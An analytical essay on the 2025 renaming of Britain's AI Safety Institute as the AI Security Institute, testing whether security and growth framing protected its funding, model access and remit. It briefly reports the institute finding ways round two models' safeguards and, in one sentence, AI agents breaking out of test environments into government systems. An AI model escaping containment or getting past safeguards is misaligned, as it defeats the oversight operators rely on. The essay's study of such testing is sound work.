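# Presenting AI safety as security and growth: what it did for Britain's AI Security Institute and what it cost

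## The institute, its renaming and the claims to be tested

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's research body for testing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Most of these models come from companies in the United States and China. Ministers founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its present name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting on defence and foreign policy.

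When the institute was renamed, ministers began presenting its work as protection against weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and as support for the economy. The government had already made economic growth its first aim, and Donald Trump had returned to the White House the month before. Some see the new language as a survival strategy that preserved funding and company cooperation for public work on AI safety when "safety" had become an awkward word. This is an interpretation, not a documented plan, and its plausibility depends a good deal on how vulnerable the institute was before the change.

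### What the institute does and what it cannot do

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation with more than 100 technical staff. They test models before and after release, measuring how far a model can help with a cyber-attack, how well its safeguards hold against someone determined to misuse it, and whether it could copy itself or escape its operators' control. The institute also does its own research, and funds more through over £15 million in grants, on how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to contain them when they do not. It gives away software, including a testing tool called Inspect. It advises ministers and allied governments, and in November 2026 its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote directly to the prime minister in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

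The institute's powers have been limited from the start. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe and bears no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Companies share information with it voluntarily. This was the usual design at the time. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all had technical staff and government status but no regulatory powers.

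Three years later, Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons report of 18 November 2026. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the public testers and the company disagree about a model's safety.

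Both weaknesses showed during 2026. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a House of Lords exchange in June in which a peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and that the company had released its technology regardless. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. The institute had no power to block their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes a Politico report in September that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, but British law had offered no remedy in the meantime.

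Ministers also created the institute without legislation. Only Parliament can change the duties and status that a statute gives a body, but ministers can give a non-statutory body a new name, focus or parent department by announcement, and they have done all three with the institute. In January 2025 the government said it intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. Yet when an MP asked about statutory powers that July, the minister Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the Lords much the same answer in October. The institute therefore depends on ministers' goodwill for its existence and on companies' goodwill for the models it tests, so the way ministers describe its work could matter a great deal.

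### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced with £100 million in April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT. Its first purpose was as much to build British capability and spread the use of AI as to make AI safe. Sunak turned it towards safety that summer and put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank that has organised a conference with the institute. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

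In the July 2024 election campaign, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Keir Starmer's new government repeated the intention in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, but did not commit to a bill in that session. The bill has been delayed ever since.

On 13 January 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), fifty recommendations from Matt Clifford, who had led the preparations for Bletchley under Sunak. Recommendation 23 was to "continue to support and grow" the institute, including its research on model testing, the foundations of safety and society's resilience to AI. Clifford called the institute's success a growing source of international influence for Britain. He made the recommendation as part of an argument that regulation,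 safety and assurance (independent checking that AI systems work as they should) can drive innovation and economic growth. Ministers accepted it the same day in the department's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), but left the amount of funding to later spending reviews.

The renaming followed a month later. In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) contrasted Burnham's priorities (the cost of living, devolution and social care) with Starmer's emphasis on growth through AI. If Starmer's language about growth had kept the institute safe, one might expect his departure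 to cause it trouble.

### Two ways of presenting the same test

The security framing presents AI risk mainly as a matter of national security and crime. The growth framing presents AI safety work as a way to build confidence in AI and so help people and firms adopt it. Ministers have often combined the two, although they are different arguments.

Suppose the institute wants to test whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Under the security framing, the official who approves the money would fund the test because an untrained attacker might gain a weapon, and the state needs to know before that happens. Under the growth framing, the same official would fund it so that the weakness can be found and fixed, because hospitals and banks will be slow to adopt a technology that the public connects with catastrophe. The scientists run the same experiment either way, but the framing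 affects who needs to hear the result (the intelligence services or the market) and what other research could be funded. For example, an AI hiring tool that marks down women doesn't threaten national security, but it gives employers a reason to hesitate before buying, so the growth framing could justify studying it where the security framing could not.

The UK government announced the new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a title that joins the security and growth arguments. The government was claiming that reducing security risks would lead to growth. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle promised jobs, lower taxes and a more efficient state, then said that none of it was possible without mitigating the risks of AI. Three weeks later the government launched a £5 million research fund,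 reasoning that tackling misuse would raise public trust, which would bring adoption and growth.

Neither argument was new in 2025. The founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had already put "both AI safety and security" within the institute's scope and predicted that safer AI would lead to wider adoption. In February 2025 ministers changed the weight they gave these arguments, and some subjects were dropped, so the date is a poor dividing line for a simple before-and-after comparison.

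### Four claims

Taken together, the survival reading and the criticisms of it come to four claims:

- The framing protected the institute's funding.
- It protected the institute's access to models, above all pre-release access, the chance to examine a model before the public can use it.
- It narrowed what the institute studied.
- It weakened the case for binding rules, meaning duties on AI developers that the law can enforce.

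Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. For instance, the institute might have lost part of its remit because of the framing and gained nothing in return.

The funding claim is more likely to be true if the institute's budget held up or grew while comparable research bodies without a security role lost money, or if ministers cited security or growth when they allocated the money. Evidence against it would include ministers having committed the money before the change, or bodies that kept the old vocabulary faring similarly. The timing already complicates the claim, because Clifford recommended expanding the institute while it still had "Safety" in its name. The growth framing could have helped to secure that support, but the new name could not.

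The claim about access would be well supported if companies opened their models earlier or more fully after February 2025, or gave national security as their reason for cooperating. It would look weak if they had been just as open before, or were equally open to testers with no security role. The institute was already testing unreleased models under its old name. The security framing could also have hurt access, because once governments treat model testing as a national security matter, the US government can readily argue that it should test American models first. The 17-day interruption of 2026 looks at least consistent with that.

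The narrowing claim concerns societal harms, which spread through the ordinary use of AI and include bias, discrimination, misinformation, job loss and emotional dependence. The founding paper set out four areas for early testing: misuse by malicious actors; the strength of safeguards; loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and nobody can correct or stop it; and societal impacts, including psychological effects, biased outputs and damage to democracy. The claim would be stronger if work on societal impacts stopped after the renaming while work in the other areas continued, and particularly if defence work replaced it. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, described the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards using frontier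 AI in defence.

Kyle (2025), however, maintained in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, that the new name described priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that his department handled bias and discrimination elsewhere. A minister has an obvious interest in saying so, but Araujo and colleagues had reported in October 2024, four months before the renaming, that some analysts already faulted the first institutes for specialising too much and perhaps neglecting fairness and bias. The renaming should therefore be judged against the work the institute was actually doing in 2024, not the intentions listed in 2023. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) made a related complaint about the government more broadly. It found that the government had concentrated on the benefits of AI for growth and had taken some important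 steps on national security, while harms to equality and privacy still needed urgent action. This is evidence about the government's priorities, but it does not by itself show that they resulted from the framing of one research body.

The strongest evidence for the claim about binding rules would be ministers citing the institute's voluntary testing, or growth, as a reason to delay a law. There is a hint of this in the Action Plan, where Clifford made preserving the trust and collaboration that the institute had built a "top priority" of any regulation of frontier models. The claim would be weaker if a bill was already slipping before February 2025, or slipped for unrelated reasons. It would also be weaker if people used the same framings to argue for legislation, and some do. The peer who complained about Fable 5 and Mythos used the institute's security findings to demand a power to delay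 or prevent launches. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued for statutory powers on the ground that Britain will not get the economic benefit of AI unless people trust it. Ministers had avoided using the growth framing in this way.

### Rival explanations

If the institute did well after 2025, the simplest explanation other than the framing is that it is good at its job. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, that Britain had built a testing body that "moves as quickly as a tech startup". Ritchie and colleagues report that its hires from leading AI companies impressed people in the industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and with attracting technical talent to government for less pay than the private sector offers. That reputation could explain both its funding and its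 access, but not why ministers changed its name.

One explanation for the institute's security focus is that it followed the danger as AI capability rose rapidly. Kyle (2025), writing to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days after Munich, cited "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security. If this explanation is right, similar bodies abroad should have moved in the same direction, whatever their governments called them.

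The incidents of 2026 came too late to explain anything that happened in 2025, but they make it much harder to judge how the new name affected the institute's later political support, since a testing body might expect support in such a year under almost any name. AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. In September the chair of the Commons science committee asked ministers, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, whether voluntary commitments were still enough after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month MPs heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long-term investigation.

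Relations with Washington are harder to separate from the claim that the renaming helped the institute survive, because a hostile turn in American politics is part of the threat it supposedly survived. Ritchie and colleagues tentatively suggest that the British government wanted its message to match that of its allies. One conservative policy specialist had called the term "AI safety" "radioactive" in some circles, and the American institute later dropped "safety" from its name. A new name would have been enough if the aim was diplomatic courtesy, but if the aim was to protect access, the effect should be visible in how American companies and officials treated the institute afterwards.

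Finally, the institute may never have been in much danger at home. A Conservative government founded it, Labour kept it, and Clifford served both. The committee that called its work "invaluable" in November 2026 has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. If no large party wanted to close the institute, the argument that presenting its work as security and growth helped it survive at home has to rest on a less obvious threat, such as a shrinking budget or a minister losing interest.

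## What official documents say about why the institute was recast

Kyle and his department explained the new name in four texts. On 14 February 2025 the department issued a press release and Kyle spoke in Munich. Ten days later he made a written statement to Parliament and wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. He did not say in any of these texts that the institute's budget, its access to models or its existence was in danger. He gave more than one reason for the change, and described the change as larger to some audiences than to others.

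### The remit of 2023

Sunak had promised an institute with a very broad remit. In October 2023 he said it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). A week later, the government described much the same range in its launch announcement, with humanity losing control of AI as the most extreme and least likely risk.

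The founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology turned this into plans. Besides testing models for biased outputs and discrimination, the institute might develop ways to search training data for bias, or to reduce the "filter bubble" effect, in which a personalised assistant shows people only what they already agree with. Disinformation came under two headings. The department classed large-scale disinformation campaigns as misuse, alongside cyber-crime and weapons, and damage to democracy and public trust as a societal impact. An institute concerned only with security could therefore keep some of the work on disinformation, but it would struggle to fit in work on bias.

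In 2023 the department also defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. By this definition, testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a chemical weapon is safety work, and so is testing for biased outputs. The department defined AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attackers who might damage them or steal from them. In 2025, Kyle instead used "security" to refer to serious risks from AI that have "security implications". Under the 2023 definitions, the new name would have suggested that the institute was becoming a cyber-security laboratory.

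Most of the 2023 plans were tentative. The department wrote that early tests would "likely cover" its four areas and that the institute "may pursue" the research projects it listed. It also left room to adjust the work within a mission of minimising surprise from advances in AI. Kyle therefore broke no firm commitment when he dropped bias as a topic, but he narrowed the institute's areas of interest, which the department had expected to expand as the institute grew.

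### What Kyle added and removed

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which the UK government set up to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Part of the team's work, on the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, supported a planned law against owning tools built for that purpose. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the Ministry of Defence's research arm), the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre. These partnerships extended an existing policy. The department had said in 2023 that the institute would draw on defence and national security expertise, and that some tests require such sensitive knowledge that only governments could run them.

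In Munich Kyle added that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open (anyone can download and run them) or closed. He said the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. Under the founding paper, the institute was to share its findings with the public, among others, where that was safe. The paper had also justified government testing partly on the grounds that it would be publicly accountable and free of commercial pressure.

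The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute still publishes research while working with the national security agencies, so this difference is easy to exaggerate. In an interview for that article, Sunak defended the institute by saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Kyle made little use of this argument in February 2025, when he mostly presented the companies as partners.

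Kyle excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work. Bias had been in the written remit, so excluding it was a real change. Excluding freedom of speech is more puzzling, because the department had never listed it among the institute's subjects. The closest subjects in the founding paper are disinformation and chatbots that promote "skewed or radical views". Kyle was apparently reassuring people who suspected that a government body for AI safety might police opinion.

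### Whether the work was to change

The press release in which Kyle said the institute's work "won't change" also announced that the institute would not focus on bias. LBC's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, written by Press Association reporters, put the two statements side by side that day. The wording varied in later texts.

| Text | Bias | Loss of control | Reason for the name |
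|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, founding paper, November 2023 | An area for testing | An area for testing | Not applicable |
| UK government, press release, 14 February 2025 | The institute "will not focus on" it | Absent | It reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications |
| Kyle, Munich speech, 14 February 2025 | Staff are "not deciding what counts" as bias | "Catastrophic" | It is what most people would expect |
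| Kyle, written statement, 24 February 2025 | The work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias | Risks may come from the models themselves | It reflects the team's essential remit |
| Kyle (2025), letter to Onwurah, 24 February 2025 | The institute "will not focus on" it | Risks may come from the models themselves | Public expectations |

The assurance and the removal can both be true only if the institute was doing little on bias by February 2025, in which case Kyle gave up a plan rather than a working programme. He came closest to claiming this in the written statement, where he used the present tense and described priorities the team had always had. Yet his letter to Onwurah, dated the same day, listed what the institute "will not" do, which sounds more like a decision. The press release and the written statement also differ on security. The press release said that protecting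 national security and citizens would "become" founding principles of the government's approach "from today", while the written statement said this would "continue to be" a driving principle.

The choice of any single verb is weak evidence, since different officials may have drafted these texts in a hurry. In the days between, critics had also objected to the loss of the bias work, which might explain why Kyle stressed continuity to Parliament.

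Kyle's phrase about deciding what counts as bias is harder to defend. The department had planned for the institute to investigate whether models produce biased outputs, much as it investigates whether they give useful help with pathogens, and nobody had asked it to rule on what bias is. He had a point, because any such test needs a definition of bias and people disagree about that along political lines. But he did not explain why the institute could not use one from existing discrimination law. He told Onwurah that his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding competition, and through its work on AI assurance.

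Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, went further than Kyle and said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". There is decent evidence that the institute emphasised security early on. An early progress report lists the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser among its outside advisers. *Our First Year*, a retrospective written before the renaming by Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, begins with catastrophic harm and cyber-attacks.

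Hogarth's claim is wrong as a description of the remit. Security may have come first from the beginning, but the remit also covered other subjects. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had explicitly addressed the manipulation of public opinion and biased AI in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on these topics.

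### Loss of control under a security label

In Munich, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". Meyer also reported that the institute no longer seemed to be concerned with AI "running amok". This was mistaken, but it was a reasonable conclusion from the press release, in which the government mentioned only the risk of people using AI to make weapons, attack computer systems, commit fraud and abuse children.

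Kyle was more restrained in his letter to Onwurah, but he still raised the subject. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people, and that the government must not ignore them. He described this as one of the security risks of "tomorrow". An AI system that escapes its operators' control has no criminal or foreign state behind it, so his idea of security cannot have required a human enemy.

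Which risks the institute would study seems to have depended on how serious the harm was. Kyle and his department repeatedly said that it would study the "most serious" risks, but they never explained how to rank them. A model that helps a terrorist kill thousands of people is plainly serious, but one might also say that of a biased system that does a different kind of damage by wrongly denying benefits to thousands of families. Without a stated threshold, it is hard to tell whether Kyle excluded bias because he thought it less harmful, because he thought other officials could handle it, or because the word had become politically awkward.

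### Growth and the Anthropic agreement

The press release emphasised growth most, starting with its headline. In Munich, Kyle added that the institute's testing was not a barrier to market access. He repeated to Parliament the argument that the benefits of AI depend on mitigating its risks, but put less emphasis on the economy. The word "growth" appears in neither the written statement nor the letter to Onwurah.

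On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The agreement came from a new Sovereign AI unit rather than the institute, and covered the use of AI in public services and scientific research. The government would also draw on Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses anonymised conversations with Claude to estimate how people use AI at work. Meyer reported that the agreement was the government's first of its kind and was not exclusive, and that neither side had mentioned financial terms.

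Ministers announced the recast institute and the agreement with Anthropic together, which made it look as if security and growth already supported each other. In the same press release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hoped to see Claude used in government agencies and promised to keep working with the institute, which tests Claude. Nothing in the documents suggests that the agreement affected any test, and Anthropic had no reason to seek leniency over releases, because the institute had no power over them. But a government that hopes to use a company's product has some reason to avoid embarrassing the company.

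Ministers continued to link security and growth after Kyle left the job. In a parliamentary answer of March 2026 on the website Parallel Parliament, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that the institute worked with the national security community to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth". He also referred to advancing "the scientific field of AI safety", so ministers had not stopped using the word "safety".

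### Kyle's own reasons

Kyle gave his most personal explanation in a television interview shortly before Munich, reported by Brooksl for the broadcaster ITN. He said he was renaming the institute because "I want to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". In his six or seven months as technology secretary, he had watched its staff examine whether new models could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and had seen companies cooperate voluntarily to reduce the dangers before release.

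This account fits Hogarth's claim, the assurance that the work would not change, and the research Kyle chose to describe. It does not explain why Kyle acted in February 2025, or why honest labelling needed a new team and an explicit promise not to work on bias.

In Munich and in the letter to Onwurah, Kyle said instead that the change brought the institute into line with what the public would expect. This is different from saying that the name matched the institute's work. The two reasons would coincide only if people had expected a security body all along, and Kyle cited no poll or consultation to show that they had. He may have meant that most people would want the state to worry about weapons before anything else. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that they would want it to stop looking at bias.

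### A signal to Washington

The argument that the institute was recast for an American audience starts with timing. On 11 February J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, told an international AI summit in Paris that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (the Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). His four priorities included avoiding excessive regulation and removing "ideological bias" from AI, according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which 60 countries signed.

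Two days later Axios (2025), an American news site, reported the coming change of name and quoted a statement Kyle had given it, which called AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress". Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) quoted the same line from an advance press release and presented the change as an effort to align with the United States. The line is in neither the press release nor the speech on the government's website. Kyle may have meant it for American readers, but if the advance release went to every newsroom, editing would explain the line's absence equally well.

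Other passages would also have pleased Washington. Kyle praised American companies for leading on security, promised results to allies and denied that testing was a barrier to the market. The promise to stay out of freedom of speech makes most sense as a message to Washington, since Vance had warned in Paris against turning American AI into a tool for censorship. But British critics could have shared that worry, so the promise does not prove that Kyle was addressing the Americans.

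The government denied that it was following the United States, but the denial was about its refusal to sign the Paris declaration on AI, not about the institute. "This isn't about the US", a Downing Street spokesperson said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, after the government had complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same reasons when writing to a member of the Lords that July. Kyle told ITN that the declaration had not dealt with his concerns about national security, which at least matches the focus he announced in Munich. UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

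There are two reasons to doubt that Vance's speech caused the renaming. Kyle is unlikely to have arranged a joint team with the Home Office in the two days between the speech and Axios's report of the new name. He also said in Munich that loss of control would be catastrophic, even though Vance had just dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The name could have been a late decision, but even then, the direction of American politics was clear before Vance spoke. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI weeks earlier, and a bill that passed a congressional committee in 2024 would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, with no "safety" in its name.

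### The survival reading and the missing testimony

No minister, official, adviser or member of the institute's staff appears to have said publicly that the renaming was a survival strategy. The institute added a note to *Our First Year* giving the date of the name change and a link, but no reason. Hogarth spoke of continuity and new partnerships. The 2026 paper *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the change of scope as a political decision rather than a technical one. That description is fair, but it doesn't establish the motive, because ministers could have made a political decision to protect the institute, to stop it studying a subject they disliked or to please an ally.

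The closest statement to the survival reading came from Washington. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, as saying, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." Carson was expressing a hope and did not claim to know why Kyle had acted.

Supporters of the survival reading can point to the American AI Safety Institute. Within a week of Munich, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the institute. Those reports came too late to have influenced Kyle, although he could have foreseen trouble. They are also weaker evidence than they appear that the word "safety" endangered the institute, because the administration was targeting employees still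 on probation, usually in their first year, and such a new body would have had many of them whatever its name.

Bhatti proposed a more drastic option for Britain in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Bhatti argued that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI, and that the new name reinforced a narrow concern with risk. A government interested only in growth might have found this proposal attractive, but Kyle kept the institute testing for dangers. There is no evidence that he or anyone else in government seriously considered the alternative, so this was not necessarily a successful defence of the institute's core work.

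The silence is only weak evidence against a survival strategy, because a minister who wanted to protect the institute from sceptics would be unlikely to say so. But one could explain away missing evidence for almost any hidden motive in the same way, so this reasoning does not support the theory. On the public record, Kyle's claim that he was describing existing work explains most of the security agenda, while the American context better explains the timing and the odd promise about freedom of speech. Both explanations are compatible with a wish to protect the institute, particularly if Kyle thought good relations with Washington would keep American models available for testing.

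Internal advice, early drafts or the recollections of those involved could still reveal a private motive. Even then, we wouldn't know whether the new name helped. Kyle could have chosen it purely for accuracy and still made the institute easier to fund, or chosen it to protect the institute and made no difference.

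## What theory and experiments predict when a risk is presented as a security matter

The likely effects of Kyle's language are easier to study than his motives, because political scientists have a theory of what happens when a politician calls something a security threat. Other researchers have studied which British public bodies survive and how people respond to different accounts of AI risk. Little of this work is about the institute, so its relevance depends on how closely the situations studied resemble the institute's.

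### From a threat to exceptional measures

In political theory, securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They kept the traditional view that security is about survival but, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they were less interested in threats themselves than in how people come to see a military, environmental, economic, societal or political issue as a matter of life and death.

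A speaker makes what Léonard and Kaunert call a "securitizing move" by presenting something as a threat to the existence of a thing people value, such as the state. The move succeeds only if an audience accepts it. The speaker can then take measures that people would normally resist, which the 1998 book, as quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*, calls "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind". For example, a minister who reports a rise in gang crime has only described a problem, but saying that gangs threaten the survival of the state is a securitizing move. If Parliament responds by allowing detention without trial, it has accepted the move and authorised an emergency measure.

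Kyle took the first step only partly. His warning in Munich about losing control of AI came close to describing an existential threat, but fraud and most cyber-attacks, which he also wanted the institute to study, don't endanger Britain's existence. In his written statement (Lords version, UK Parliament website), he described a threat to a "new era of prosperity and wealth creation". Buzan and his co-authors allowed for economic threats, but slower adoption of AI would hardly threaten Britain's survival.

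The third step is mostly missing. Of the changes Kyle announced, the secrecy about some test results fits the theory best. He did not seek a power to inspect models or stop their release, so companies remained as free as before. Under a strict reading of the theory, he made a securitising move that did not lead to securitisation. Some later scholars count any distinctive policy as the third step, even if it is not exceptional. Under that broader reading, the theory fits the renaming, but it also fits much ordinary crime policy.

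### Who had to be convinced

According to Stritzel (2007), the theory's basic elements include the speaker, the act of speaking and the audience. Critics have complained that the theory is vague about who counts as the audience. This is a practical problem in the institute's case, because Kyle had several possible audiences and each controlled something different.

The Treasury controlled the institute's funding. If its officials accepted that AI was a security threat, one would expect them to fund the institute more generously or protect it from cuts, and to give security as the reason. The companies that controlled the models needed less persuading, because they had let the institute test unreleased models when it still had "Safety" in its name. Public opinion could matter indirectly, since ministers might hesitate to cut a body that voters thought was protecting them.

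Washington is the oddest candidate for an audience persuaded that AI threatens survival. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) presents the refusal to sign the Paris declaration and the new name as parts of one turn away from AI safety and towards American priorities. But Vance had just dismissed worries about safety, and the Trump administration could welcome the new name simply because it disliked the old one. That could have been very useful to the institute, but as diplomacy, which has little to do with securitisation theory. The theory most clearly supports the survival reading in the case of the Treasury, where it predicts more money.

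### Which public bodies survive

Research on the closure of public bodies gives a better idea of how much danger the institute was in. *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, examines British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 using survival models, which estimate how different factors change a body's risk of closing at a given time. It concludes that "politics trumps performance". Ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Missing official targets did not raise an agency's risk of closure, and replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Agencies that relied less on the government's budget had some protection.

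The institute fairly closely resembles an executive agency, though it is not one. The UK government's *Executive Agencies Guidance* says that ministers create these agencies by administrative action, without a legal instrument, and that their staff remain civil servants in the parent department. Judged by the findings of James and colleagues, the institute looked vulnerable in early 2025 because another party's ministers had founded it, it was often in the news, and it depended on public money. The findings also count against the idea that it survived simply by being good at its job, though not decisively, because meeting official targets is different from having a reputation that persuades companies to hand over their models.

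The renaming could also have helped without anyone planning it. If new ministers close agencies to make their mark, renaming one may be an easier way to do so. Kyle could show that he had changed something while the staff carried on testing. This is speculation, since James and colleagues did not study renaming as an alternative to closure.

Other studies suggest that the change of government in 2024 was less dangerous. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 British bodies between 1985 and 2008, of which 420 closed. They excluded executive agencies and studied bodies meant to be more independent of ministers. A body faced essentially no extra risk of closure when the current government was ideologically distant from the one that had founded it. O'Leary (2015) found that political turnover had no significant effect on which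 bodies the coalition government listed for abolition or merger in 2010, though advisory bodies were five times more likely to be listed than other types. These findings may differ from the earlier ones partly because the studies covered different kinds of body. A new minister may also matter more than a new party.

Greasley and Hanretty found that a body's risk of closure varied a lot with its purpose and legal form. In any given year, regulators were about half as likely to be closed as bodies that represented groups such as consumers. Bodies that supplied expertise were about a quarter less likely to be closed than those representative bodies, but that result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Non-ministerial departments and executive public bodies, which tend to be larger and to have their own legal standing, were a little over half as likely to be closed as advisory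 committees. Governments may give regulatory duties to bodies they already mean to keep, but on this evidence the best protection for the institute would have been a regulator's duties or a separate legal form, neither of which Kyle gave it.

Greasley and Hanretty also argue that renaming a body can harm it, because outsiders attach their beliefs about its competence to its name. Renaming "wipes away" those beliefs, in their view, and the body must earn its reputation again. The institute probably lost little this way, because it kept its initials, chair and scientists. In Washington, losing some of the old associations may have helped it.

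The Food Standards Agency is a closer parallel to the survival reading. In 2010 a new government reportedly considered abolishing it. The agency survived, but ministers took back its responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food was what it was sold as. When shops were later found to have sold horse meat as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to those reforms. A body can therefore stay open by giving up part of its remit, and the harm may not appear for some years. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that British bodies may generally survive changes of government by adapting just enough to the new ministers' wishes. Dommett and Skelcher (2014), in *Opening the Black Box of Administrative Reform*, similarly found that both an agency's legal structure and its response to a threat of closure made a difference.

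The danger to look for may be less formal than abolition, however. Ministers could have shrunk the AI Security Institute or moved its staff to other work without closing it, and studies that count closures would have missed this. The Institute for Government's *Abolishing public bodies* (2023) advises ministers to examine the legislation behind a body before they close it, but the AI Security Institute had none. When the UK government reviewed its arm's-length bodies, it presumed that each would be affected unless there was a compelling case for its separate existence, and it expected to bring large policy functions back into departments. The institute was already inside a department.

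### Stronger measures or weaker rules

According to securitisation theory, the government should find it easier to impose controls on AI companies if an audience accepts that AI is a grave threat. This seems to conflict with critics' fear that the renaming weakened the case for binding rules.

Strong measures need not be laws, which resolves part of the conflict. A government can act forcefully through secret tests, private agreements or pressure on company executives, and a minister who thinks a threat is urgent may find these quicker than passing a bill. Security language could therefore increase state power over AI companies without creating any published legal duties for them.

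The effect of presenting a risk as a security matter also depends on what the threat is supposed to be. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how officials and companies, mainly in the United States and China, use national security as an argument against regulation. They say the real danger is that a rival country will win the race to build advanced AI, and that safety rules would slow their own side down. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI warned the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

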